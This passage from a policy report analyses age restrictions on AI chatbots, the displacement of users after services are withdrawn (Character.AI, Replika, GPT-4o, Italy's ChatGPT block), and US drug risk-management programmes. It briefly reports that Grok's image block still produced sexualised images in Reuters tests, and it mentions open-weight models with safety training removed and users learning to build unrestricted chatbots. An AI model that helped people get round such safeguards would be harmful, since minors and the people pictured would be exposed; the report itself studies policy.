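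Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues against requiring age checks for all users. She objects that self-reported ages are easy to falsify, that ID checks take away adults' anonymity and exclude people without documents, and that age-based bans would cut young people off from useful support. She also expects constitutional challenges in the United States, since adults who can't or won't verify their age would lose access to lawful speech. She is less opposed to age estimation, writing in ITIF's *Meta Enlists AI to Enforce Age Restrictions* (2026) that reliable estimates made without collecting and storing personal information would avoid many of these problems.

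She also doubts that bans work, because children often circumvent them. Australia is the main test of this. Since 10 December 2025 it has required the largest social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and in January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have had accounts on several platforms, and it leaves out accounts that the platforms missed or that children opened afterwards.

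Ambrose instead proposes that device makers offer parents a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, when setting up a child's phone or computer, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content. Adults would not have to prove anything, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more data.

The weakness is that parents would have to opt in. Suppose the parents of 60% of the minors in the example switched the flag on and it always worked. The flag would protect 60,000 minors and restrict no adults, while the estimator would protect 90,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults. But the 40,000 minors the flag missed would disproportionately include those whose parents monitor their online activity least, and who may most need the protection.

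## Withdrawing a service or feature: displacement and costs

People who lose access to an AI service can stop doing what they used it for, find a way back in, or go elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of restricted users to another product, provider or account. Providers rarely see much of it because their records show only that the users left.

Most of the evidence comes from abrupt withdrawals, which can serve as natural experiments. When an outside event removes some people's access, researchers compare their behaviour before and after, ideally alongside that of similar people who kept access.

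### The displacement formula

Whether a withdrawal reduces harm overall depends on what happens to the people who move:

net harm avoided = harm prevented here − (share displaced × harm at the substitute)

The last term is the harm that would occur if the whole restricted group moved to the substitute. Suppose a companion app causes 100 serious harms a year among its under-18 users, and a ban prevents all of them on that app. The net harm avoided would be:

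| Share displaced | Substitute half as harmful | Equally harmful | Three times as harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| 60% | 70 | 40 | −80 |

Displacement to a substitute can shrink the benefit of withdrawing a service, but it can't turn that benefit into a loss unless the substitute is worse than the original. If the substitute is three times as harmful, the withdrawal does more harm than good once more than a third of users move there.

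The table assumes that the people who move face the same average risk as everyone else. They may well face more, since the users most attached to an app have the strongest reason to look for another one. The table also assumes that nobody evades the ban. If 30% of the minors stay on the original app, the harm prevented there falls from 100 to about 70. The formula also leaves out any benefits of the service.

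### OxyContin and heroin

A well-known example of harmful displacement comes from drug policy. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, and so harder to snort or inject.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the drug was reformulated. In states where misuse had been more common, it fell further, but heroin deaths also rose more. Alpert and colleagues attributed up to 80% of the threefold increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the reformulation.

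*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the reformulation, and climbed faster where heroin had already been easier to get. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. The paper estimates that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented.

In the formula, the two sides cancelled out, which can happen without every misuser switching to heroin. If heroin were ten times as deadly per user, one misuser in ten switching would be enough. Anyone who counted only OxyContin deaths would have judged the new pill a success.

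The reformulation changed the product, not who could obtain it, so it is more like removing a feature than banning certain users. Physical dependence also gives people a stronger reason to seek a substitute than most chatbot users are likely to have.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy lost access to ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, after an order from its data protection authority, and regained it at the end of the month. Neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so researchers could estimate the effect of losing access by subtracting the change in those countries from the change in Italy (a method called difference-in-differences).

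Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found that people used more tools for getting around internet blocks, and suggested that programmers had lost working time looking for ways to regain access.

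The 50% figure reflects a small absolute change in releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to download. On an average day only about 2.4% of the programmers published one, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and their total activity on the site did not change systematically.

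*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced this paper. It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and measures output differently. In the new analysis, the block had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been wasting their time. Kreitmeir and Raschky call their evidence of circumvention "tentative".

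*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. Searches for VPNs, which are commonly used to get around blocks, rose during the block and returned to their earlier level when it ended. This is consistent with people trying to regain access, but searches don't show whether anyone succeeded, and the study could not observe which users got around the block.

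If some programmers got around the block, the average fall would understate the effect on those who lost access. For instance, if 30% of the affected programmers had kept their access, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 12.4% among the rest.

The two research teams' results are hard to reconcile. Both teams studied the loss of one product while others stayed available in Italy, including GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Both also studied people writing code, so their results provide little evidence about students or people who used ChatGPT for company. The authority had acted because of privacy concerns, but neither team measured whether Italians' data became safer.

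### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play for all users, including adults who had paid for it. Users kept their companions, but the companions behaved differently. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the change to study what happens when people feel that a companion no longer has the same identity.

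*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the main figure from that research, a rise in posts about mental health from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on Replika's Reddit forum after the update. Some users wrote that their companion had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

The increase was sudden, so the update probably caused it. But people who post on a forum about their companion are probably more attached to it than the average user, and one upset person can write many posts. We therefore can't infer from the figure what share of users suffered, or how badly. De Freitas and colleagues also note that the company may have adjusted its filters several times, although their results suggest that the first update had the largest effect. The forum data measure a cost of the removal, but not whether it protected minors from sexual content. In March 2023 the company restored the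 feature to existing users.

OpenAI met a similar reaction when it withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but customers protested, and within days it restored access for those who paid. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

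Unlike OxyContin's, GPT-4o's nearest substitute was probably safer than the original. Anyone who opened ChatGPT after the withdrawal got a newer model, and in Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies less than a third as often as GPT-4o.

The users who cared most about GPT-4o may have left ChatGPT to find something similar. OpenAI's 0.1% figure covers only the people who were choosing the model before OpenAI withdrew it, so the share who then moved to other companies' products is unknown.

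### Character.AI removes open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's withdrawal affected far more young people. By October 2025 regulators were questioning the company and several families had sued it, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the service.

On 29 October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit over the following weeks (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025), so the limit served to wind down use before the ban.

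Character.AI began removing chat for minors on 24 November, first in the United States and then elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Some of the heaviest teenage users got several more weeks, with chats of up to an hour, to "help minimize disruption" (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Minors could still use the site to make videos and other material with its characters. They could also use Stories, a new feature in which the user chooses how a plot develops.

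Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step", but told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. The Spark, a newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, described the ban as "an abrupt experiment on a generation of chatbot users". The company published no results, including any comparison between the teenagers who got extra weeks and those who did not. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the company gave the extra time to the heaviest users.

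The ban ended some harmless or useful activities for minors along with the dangerous conversations. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* describes research that found teenagers using the characters for playful and creative experiments.

### Whether minors still got through

The ban affected only the minors whom Character.AI could identify. A group of state attorneys general described the problem in an October 2026 court notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises. People in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18. The attorneys general think the company probably also recorded many minors as adults, because it had no adequate age checks between 2022 and 2025. They added that users could circumvent the ban and that it did not cover Stories.

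A New York Times reporter who followed a small group of teenagers for about a year found that they could still use the chatbots after the ban took effect, though by then they did so only occasionally (*What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots*, reprinted in The Star, 2026). Deniz Demir, Character.AI's head of safety engineering, said the company's age-prediction model focuses on active accounts, so it is less likely to detect a minor who rarely logs on.

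The system misses occasional users. That gap is tolerable for harms such as dependence, where those users are least at risk. But if a single conversation about self-harm can go badly wrong, they need protection too.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, after the ban. It found that Character.AI and three other companion services had previously relied mainly on users to state their own age.

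*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, also describes how easy it was to sign up with a false age, but its evidence of continued access is anecdotal. None of these sources estimates what share of minors the ban missed. They show that some teenagers got through, but not whether the ban stopped half of the others or nearly all of them.

### Where the teenagers went

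Some Character.AI users moved to small sites with weaker protections. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) draws on a review of dozens of companion platforms and interviews with four developers. After the ban, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers advertised to them there. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were aged roughly 16 to 25.

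Many of the platforms only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. The characters on offer included one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Some developers could read users' private conversations, and one had wrongly told his users that their chats were encrypted. Another site, OpenCharacter, let people connect their own AI models, including open-weight models with the safety training removed.

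These reports show that some displacement happened and that some of the substitutes were worse, but not how much displacement there was. Developers have a commercial reason to overstate their growth, and OpenCharacter, which claimed 100,000 users, collected no data on age. Even if all of those users were minors displaced from Character.AI in the United States, they would be less than 5% of the 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18. If only one minor in twenty moved, the substitute would have to be more than twenty times as harmful for the ban to increase harm overall.

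But OpenCharacter was one of dozens of sites, and teenagers also had larger alternatives. The teenagers in the New York Times report had used several companion apps before the ban, and had encountered the most disturbing sexual content on PolyBuzz and Janitor AI. Nobody has published the total number who moved to other apps.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers quit Character.AI before the ban because new filters had made it frustrating, while others lost interest once they had more of a social life. In The Star's report, one boy used chatbots less after he started a relationship. Another stopped after his tablet broke and found months later that he no longer felt drawn to them. For at least some people, demand for a companion is evidently less fixed than an opioid addiction, so it is unsafe to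 assume that everyone who loses a chatbot will look for another. However, people who post about quitting or talk to a reporter are not a representative sample.

The law firm CMS argued in *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) that an outright ban risks pushing children towards products with weaker safeguards or none. It preferred rules on how companies design chatbots. One way to reduce this risk is to restrict the substitutes as well. In Australia, where new codes apply to companion chatbots generally, eSafety reports that one service, Chub AI, withdrew from the country and another, Chai, began to require a subscription for chats. The subscription probably keeps out some children who can't pay, though it doesn't check users' ages.

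Market-wide rules leave users with fewer easy alternatives but do not remove the demand. Cristina López G, who has studied harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that some users were already forming communities to teach each other how to build unrestricted ones.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. The filings point mostly to causes other than the loss of its teenage users.

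Character.AI told the court that high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement", were among the reasons it could not generate enough cash (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). The passages quoted from the filings do not mention the ban. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

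The company was losing money well before it restricted minors. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing power, while its revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue, in line with their share of declared accounts, losing all of it would have cost at most about half a million dollars a month. Their true contribution could have been larger, since some were very heavy users and others had adult accounts. Any fall in traffic after the ban would also be hard to interpret, because the company also added many advertisements, tightened its filters and replaced models that users liked, as 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes.

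The bankruptcy threatens the ban itself. The attorneys general pointed out that the restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it, so they want any buyer to keep limits on minors' open-ended chats. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no suitable bid appeared. Closure would take companions away from adults too, displacing a much larger group than the ban did.

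### Restrictions imposed within days

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how users can get round a restriction without leaving the product. In early January 2026, people were using it on the social network X to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make such images there, and free users could still turn to Grok's separate app. About a week later, the company announced that it had blocked everyone on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

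Reuters reporters then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and each other. They reported in February that it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person pictured had not agreed. A few reporters' tests can't measure how much abuse declined across X, but they do show that the block was unreliable.

Any such restriction is more complicated for Grok because people can use it through a mobile app, a website and an account on X. A limit on one of these displaces users to another unless the company applies it to all of them. Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, had to examine each separately when it tested Grok with accounts representing teenagers. Its testers found companion characters that engaged in erotic role-play with teenage users.

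On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, Jon Keegan reported for Sherwood News. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until 1 July.

An order aimed at one group removed the models from everybody, including American customers and the vetted partners testing Mythos 5. A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't quickly exclude only some of them. As with Microsoft's short-lived chatbot Tay, probably few businesses had time to depend on the models.

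Anthropic said that officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that the same technique could also affect other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.5, and the withdrawal denied them only what Fable 5 could do beyond that model. That difference may not have been trivial, since GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos Preview, Anthropic's earlier model of the same class, on Epoch AI's index. There is no public count of users who moved to other models during the 19 days, and no estimate of any attacks the order prevented.

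### Open-weight models as a substitute

A provider can do less about open-weight models than about any other substitute. Suppose a company withdraws a hacking capability that would have contributed to 100 equally severe attacks a year, and 90% of the attackers switch to an open-weight model while the rest stop. If that model would support only 20 attacks a year with all the original attackers using it, those who switch would carry out 18, so the withdrawal would avoid 82. Once open models improve enough to support 90, those who switch would carry out 81, and the withdrawal would avoid only 19.

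A withdrawal can even increase the number of attacks. The provider of a hosted service might notice an attack and close the account. If nobody monitors the open-weight model and its users can therefore carry out 120 attacks, the withdrawal adds 8 attacks. Any benefit may also be brief if open models are as close behind closed ones as Bengio and colleagues estimate.

Running a model at home takes effort and suitable hardware, but a small company can do that work for ordinary users. One developer interviewed by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism built his companion site in three weeks. According to the bankruptcy filings, Character.AI had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Competitors can therefore build a similar product from similar models, without the age checks.

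A provider that withdraws a service or feature has more influence over how many users move to other services than over what those services are like. A replacement that people are willing to use can keep them on a service with some safeguards, as newer versions of ChatGPT probably did for many GPT-4o users. Character.AI tried the same with Stories, but the attorneys general objected that the ban did not cover it. A substitute similar enough to the original to hold teenagers' interest may carry some of the same risks.

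## Drug risk-management programmes and what they achieved

Some drugs help most people who take them but are too dangerous to sell with only a warning on the label. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep such a drug on the market by requiring a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive it. The first REMS date from 2008, and researchers have since studied whether doctors and patients follow the conditions and, less often, whether the conditions prevent harm.

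### What the law allows

Congress created the REMS in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can require one if it decides one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It can do this before approving the drug, or once the drug is on sale if new safety information appears. For a new drug, it must consider how many people are likely to use it, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how long treatment lasts, how serious the possible harms are (and how common they are among such patients without the drug), and whether the active ingredient is new.

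The FDA sets the requirements, but the manufacturer must design, run and evaluate the programme. For a brand-name drug, the manufacturer must normally submit an assessment after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. The FDA can add a medication guide, which is a leaflet explaining the risks to patients, or a communication plan, under which the manufacturer informs doctors through letters and professional societies.

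The strictest measures are the elements to assure safe use (ETASU). The FDA can impose them only on an effective drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw. If it first approved the drug without them, it must also conclude that the milder measures are not enough. The law lists six kinds:

| What the FDA can require | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Training, experience or certification for prescribers | Doctors had to complete training before prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid |
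| Certification for pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug | Only certified pharmacies could dispense riociguat, which treats high blood pressure in the lungs |
| Dispensing only in certain settings | Only hospitals and infusion centres could give Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug that can cause life-threatening reactions |
| Proof of safe conditions before dispensing | Women taking isotretinoin, an acne drug, needed a negative pregnancy test |
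| Monitoring of each patient | Patients taking bosentan, another lung drug, needed monthly liver tests |
| Enrolment of each patient in a registry | Patients taking vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug that can damage vision, joined a registry |

A drug can have several of these at once. The law requires ETASU to be proportionate to the risk and not "unduly burdensome" on patients' access, particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from medical care.

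Over time the programmes have become fewer and stricter. In *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department, counted 199 programmes approved between 2008 and 2011. Only 32 had ETASU, and 119 consisted of a medication guide. The FDA soon dropped most of the medication-guide programmes because it could require the leaflet without a REMS. By late 2014 about 75 programmes remained, 39 of them with ETASU, according to Slatko's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2015). In May 2023 there were 63, and 59 had ETASU.

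### How iPLEDGE works

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne that other drugs have not cleared. It also causes severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy. The FDA and the manufacturers tried several programmes to prevent this before introducing iPLEDGE in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (2006) reports that SMART, the programme immediately before iPLEDGE, had limited success. Under iPLEDGE, a pharmacy can't dispense the drug until a central database authorises it.

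For a patient who could become pregnant, the original process went as follows:

1. The patient, doctor, pharmacy and wholesaler all register in the database. (Men who take the drug have to register too, but they don't need pregnancy tests.)
2. The patient signs a consent form and chooses two forms of contraception, which they must use for at least a month before treatment. Complete abstinence is the alternative.
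3. The doctor enters the results of two negative pregnancy tests.
4. Every month, the patient takes another test. The doctor provides counselling and enters the result and the two contraceptives. The patient separately enters the same two contraceptives, and the answers must match.
5. The pharmacist obtains authorisation and dispenses a month's supply. All of this has to happen within seven days of the test.
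6. The patient continues with contraception for a month after the last dose.

A patient who missed the first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before trying again, which people called the "19-day lockout".

Even a reliable patient can miss a window. Suppose a course lasts five months, and each month there is a 95% chance that the patient, doctor and pharmacy all complete their steps on time. The chance of missing no window is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one patient in four would have at least one delay. That is a heavy burden for a patient who was never at risk of pregnancy, but the rule applies to everyone the programme classifies as able to become pregnant.

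### Pregnancies before and after iPLEDGE

Reported pregnancies among isotretinoin users fell after iPLEDGE began, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the programme caused. Tkachenko and colleagues counted the reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, and after 2011 they ranged from 218 to 310 a year, according to the Harvard Gazette.

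That is a fall of at least 60% from the peak. But 2006 was also iPLEDGE's first year, and its new compulsory monthly tests probably detected some pregnancies that nobody would have reported before. Measuring from that year could therefore exaggerate the improvement.

The pregnancy rate fell less than the number of reported pregnancies. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) gives a peak rate of 0.65% in the programme's first year and annual rates of 0.3% to 0.5% afterwards, a fall of roughly a quarter to a half. If both sets of figures are right, part of the drop in reports came from fewer women taking the drug.

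In an editorial that MDedge's *iPledge* summarises, Arielle Nagler suggested further explanations, including wider use of long-acting contraceptives such as implants, better education about contraception, and doctors growing tired of filing reports. She also pointed out that the rate stopped falling after 2011.

Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, avoided some of these problems by comparing patients in one health system under iPLEDGE and under SMART. They found no evidence that iPLEDGE significantly reduced the risk of pregnancy, but there were only 29 pregnancies across both periods. If the two groups had been the same size and iPLEDGE had halved the risk, one would expect about 19 of those pregnancies under SMART and 10 under iPLEDGE. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven even if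 iPLEDGE had no effect, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit.

Canada offers another comparison because its pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary. Researchers there followed 59,271 women and girls who took isotretinoin in four provinces. They found between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on how they defined a pregnancy, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. This is close to iPLEDGE's 3 to 5 per 1,000, which suggests that iPLEDGE's compulsory database may add little. But the American figure probably misses more pregnancies because it relies on people reporting them, and the two countries differ in other ways, such as access to contraception.

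The database also depends on what people enter. A patient who names two contraceptives each month gets the drug whether or not they use them. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patients' charts, found so much conflicting data that it questioned whether the system worked.

### The failures of December 2021

On 13 December 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new online platform. Many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not get into their accounts, and some waited hours to reach the help line. Patients who had a prescription and a valid pregnancy test still couldn't collect the drug, and those tests expired after seven days. The central database made iPLEDGE hard to bypass, but it also let one faulty upgrade interrupt treatment across the country.

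The FDA has since relaxed some of the rules. In November 2023 it told manufacturers to let patients take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment, if the doctor agrees, and to remove the 19-day wait. The FDA approved the formal changes on 9 February 2026, and they were due to take effect 180 days later, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. In the meantime, the agency chose not to enforce some of the old testing requirements.

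Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. Home tests save patients a monthly trip but are easier to fake, and the FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* tells doctors who rely on them to take steps to prevent faking.

### Fentanyl for patients who should not have received it

Fast-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and sprays, can stop a person's breathing. The FDA approved them only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in people who are "opioid-tolerant", meaning they already take opioids around the clock and their bodies have adapted. In someone who isn't tolerant, any dose can be fatal.

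A single risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) has covered all transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl products since March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to enrol and sign an agreement, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme through a freedom of information request for their 2019 paper, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*.

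The programme seemed to be working in the manufacturers' surveys. After one year, 87% of respondents knew that patients who were not opioid-tolerant must not take the drugs, and after five years 92% did. However, only about 6% of the prescribers contacted answered before the surveys closed, and each respondent received $125.

Insurance claims showed much worse results. In the manufacturers' four-year report, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not taken enough opioids in the preceding week to count as tolerant. In a more detailed analysis a year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4% by product.

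One reason is that the programme never required anyone to check a patient's tolerance against their records. At first, doctors had to sign a statement that read "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, the FDA changed the wording so that doctors only had to confirm that they understood the definition of opioid tolerance.

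Training also can't correct a doctor who knows the rule and disagrees with it. In the four-year survey, 34% of prescribers said they prescribed the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. Their main reasons were that the drugs worked well, acted fast, or helped when other medicines had failed.

The manufacturers could suspend or remove doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance, but they reported no removals and no cases of such prescribing. If their checks had identified one in a thousand of the patients in the claims data, they would have found about 13 cases.

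The FDA responded slowly. It first asked for an analysis of insurance claims in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began, and Rollman and colleagues found that its replies generally took eight to ten months. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme "is not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". It announced stricter requirements in 2019, which Caleb Alexander, one of Rollman's co-authors, called a "great place to start" (Healio, 2019). The programme now has a patient registry, but the HHS Office of Inspector General, in its follow-up *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, still lists as open its recommendation that the FDA use the registry to look for inappropriate prescribing.

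These findings do not show that the programme had no effect, because the manufacturers' claims analyses had no figure from before 2012 for comparison. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, using prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare Part D, the US government's drug insurance for older and disabled people. They estimated the trend before March 2012, projected it forward, and measured how far actual prescribing departed from it.

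| Outcome | When the programme began | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions | Fell 26.7% | Rose 2% a month on average |
| Share of first prescriptions going to patients without known tolerance | Fell 22.5%, from an average of about 30% before | Kept falling, by about 2% a month |
| Share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer | No clear change | No clear change |

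Overall opioid prescribing did not drop in March 2012, so a wider change in attitudes to opioids probably doesn't explain the sudden fall in fentanyl prescriptions. But fentanyl prescriptions began to rise again after about a year and returned to their earlier level, even though fewer doctors were writing them. The doctors who stayed in the programme must have been writing more each.

The lasting improvement was in tolerance. This does not contradict the manufacturers' high figures, because a programme can reduce a problem and still leave much of it. The two analyses also covered different patients, and Fleischman and colleagues used a stricter definition of lacking tolerance, counting only patients who fell short over every period they checked, from 7 to 90 days.

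The rule about cancer had much less effect. About two-thirds of the Medicare patients had no cancer diagnosis in the year they filled their prescription, and the share of prescriptions going to such patients did not clearly fall.

### Bosentan's missing liver tests

Bosentan can damage the liver, so its programme requires a liver test before treatment and every month during it. Doctors must confirm that they reviewed the first test and ordered the rest. In *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing*, Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues (2015) looked for those tests in the insurance claims of 742 patients who started the drug between 2001 and 2013.

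Only 70.5% of the patients had a claim for a test in the 90 days before their first supply. Among those who received at least twelve supplies, the share with a recent test ranged from 53% to 64%, depending on the refill. Overall, 29.3% of patients had a test for fewer than half of their supplies. A March 2006 letter reminding doctors about the tests made no visible difference.

Some of the missing tests may have taken place without appearing in the claims, for example at a free clinic or through a manufacturer's scheme. Blanchette and colleagues tried to allow for one such gap by assuming that every hospital stay of two days or more included a test. Actual compliance could also have been lower than these figures, because a claim for a test doesn't show whether the doctor read the result or stopped the drug when the result was bad.

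Isotretinoin's programme linked each month's supply to a recorded test result, whereas bosentan's relied on doctors and patients to confirm that they were following the rules. This probably made it easier for patients to receive bosentan without a test. But the study can't show whether the missing tests led to liver damage. It recorded only three diagnoses of acute liver failure among patients taking bosentan, too few to compare those who had their tests with those who didn't.

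### How few programmes could show success

The inspector general's 2013 review covered 49 programmes whose manufacturers had submitted an assessment that the FDA had then reviewed. The FDA had concluded that only seven of them were meeting all their goals:

| Strictest part of the programme | Programmes reviewed | Met all goals | Fell short | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
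| Medication guide | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Communication plan | 19 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| ETASU | 19 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All programmes | 49 | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

The programmes for the riskiest drugs did worst, with one success out of 19. The other 18 may still have protected patients, because a programme with several goals counted as falling short if it missed one, and many of the goals concerned knowledge. In 14 of the 21 programmes that fell short, the FDA found that patients did not know enough about the risks. A patient who can't describe a drug's dangers in a survey may still be safer because a pharmacist insists on a blood test. A programme could also meet an educational goal without preventing any injuries.

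The 17 programmes that the FDA could not judge are arguably more worrying. Often the manufacturer had left out information, or had surveyed too few people. Nearly half of the 49 assessments (23) lacked something the FDA had asked for, and the FDA had no power to punish a manufacturer for that. (It could impose fines for late assessments, but it had never done so, although ten arrived late.)

Problems also persisted between assessments. Where the HHS Office of Inspector General could compare two successive reviews, 19 of the 22 weaknesses found in the first reappeared in the second.

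The law told the FDA to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug every year, including their effect on patients' access. By the end of 2011 it had completed only one evaluation, of isotretinoin, when it should have done several. That evaluation ran into trouble because nobody had good data on how people used the drug before the programme. The FDA replied that it had been busy setting up programmes and that new ones need time before they can be judged. It accepted six of the review's seven recommendations and agreed only that Congress should consider the seventh, which would have made the requests for information enforceable.

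*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) summarises later research on other drugs, which found varying results. Doctors prescribed eltrombopag, a drug for a blood-clotting disorder, less often for unapproved uses while its programme was in force. A programme for drugs that stimulate red blood cells made no detectable difference to how often doctors started patients on them without good evidence. Between 2012 and 2016, only 28% of the doctors who prescribed long-acting opioids took the training that their programme offered.

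### What patients and doctors thought of the programmes

The same research group interviewed 63 patients and caregivers, and separately 31 doctors, about four drugs with demanding programmes. Two of the drugs, riociguat and vigabatrin, appear in the table of examples above. The others were natalizumab, which treats multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease but can lead to an often fatal brain infection, and sodium oxybate, a sedative for narcolepsy.

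In *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022), 54% of patients and caregivers described difficulties getting the drug that were unrelated to insurance. Some people taking natalizumab had to travel a long way to a certified infusion centre, and one had repeatedly asked to switch drugs because of the travel. A patient prescribed riociguat waited almost a month for the forms and a certified pharmacy. Sodium oxybate came only by post and an adult had to sign for it, which was awkward for people with jobs, though one patient loved the home delivery.

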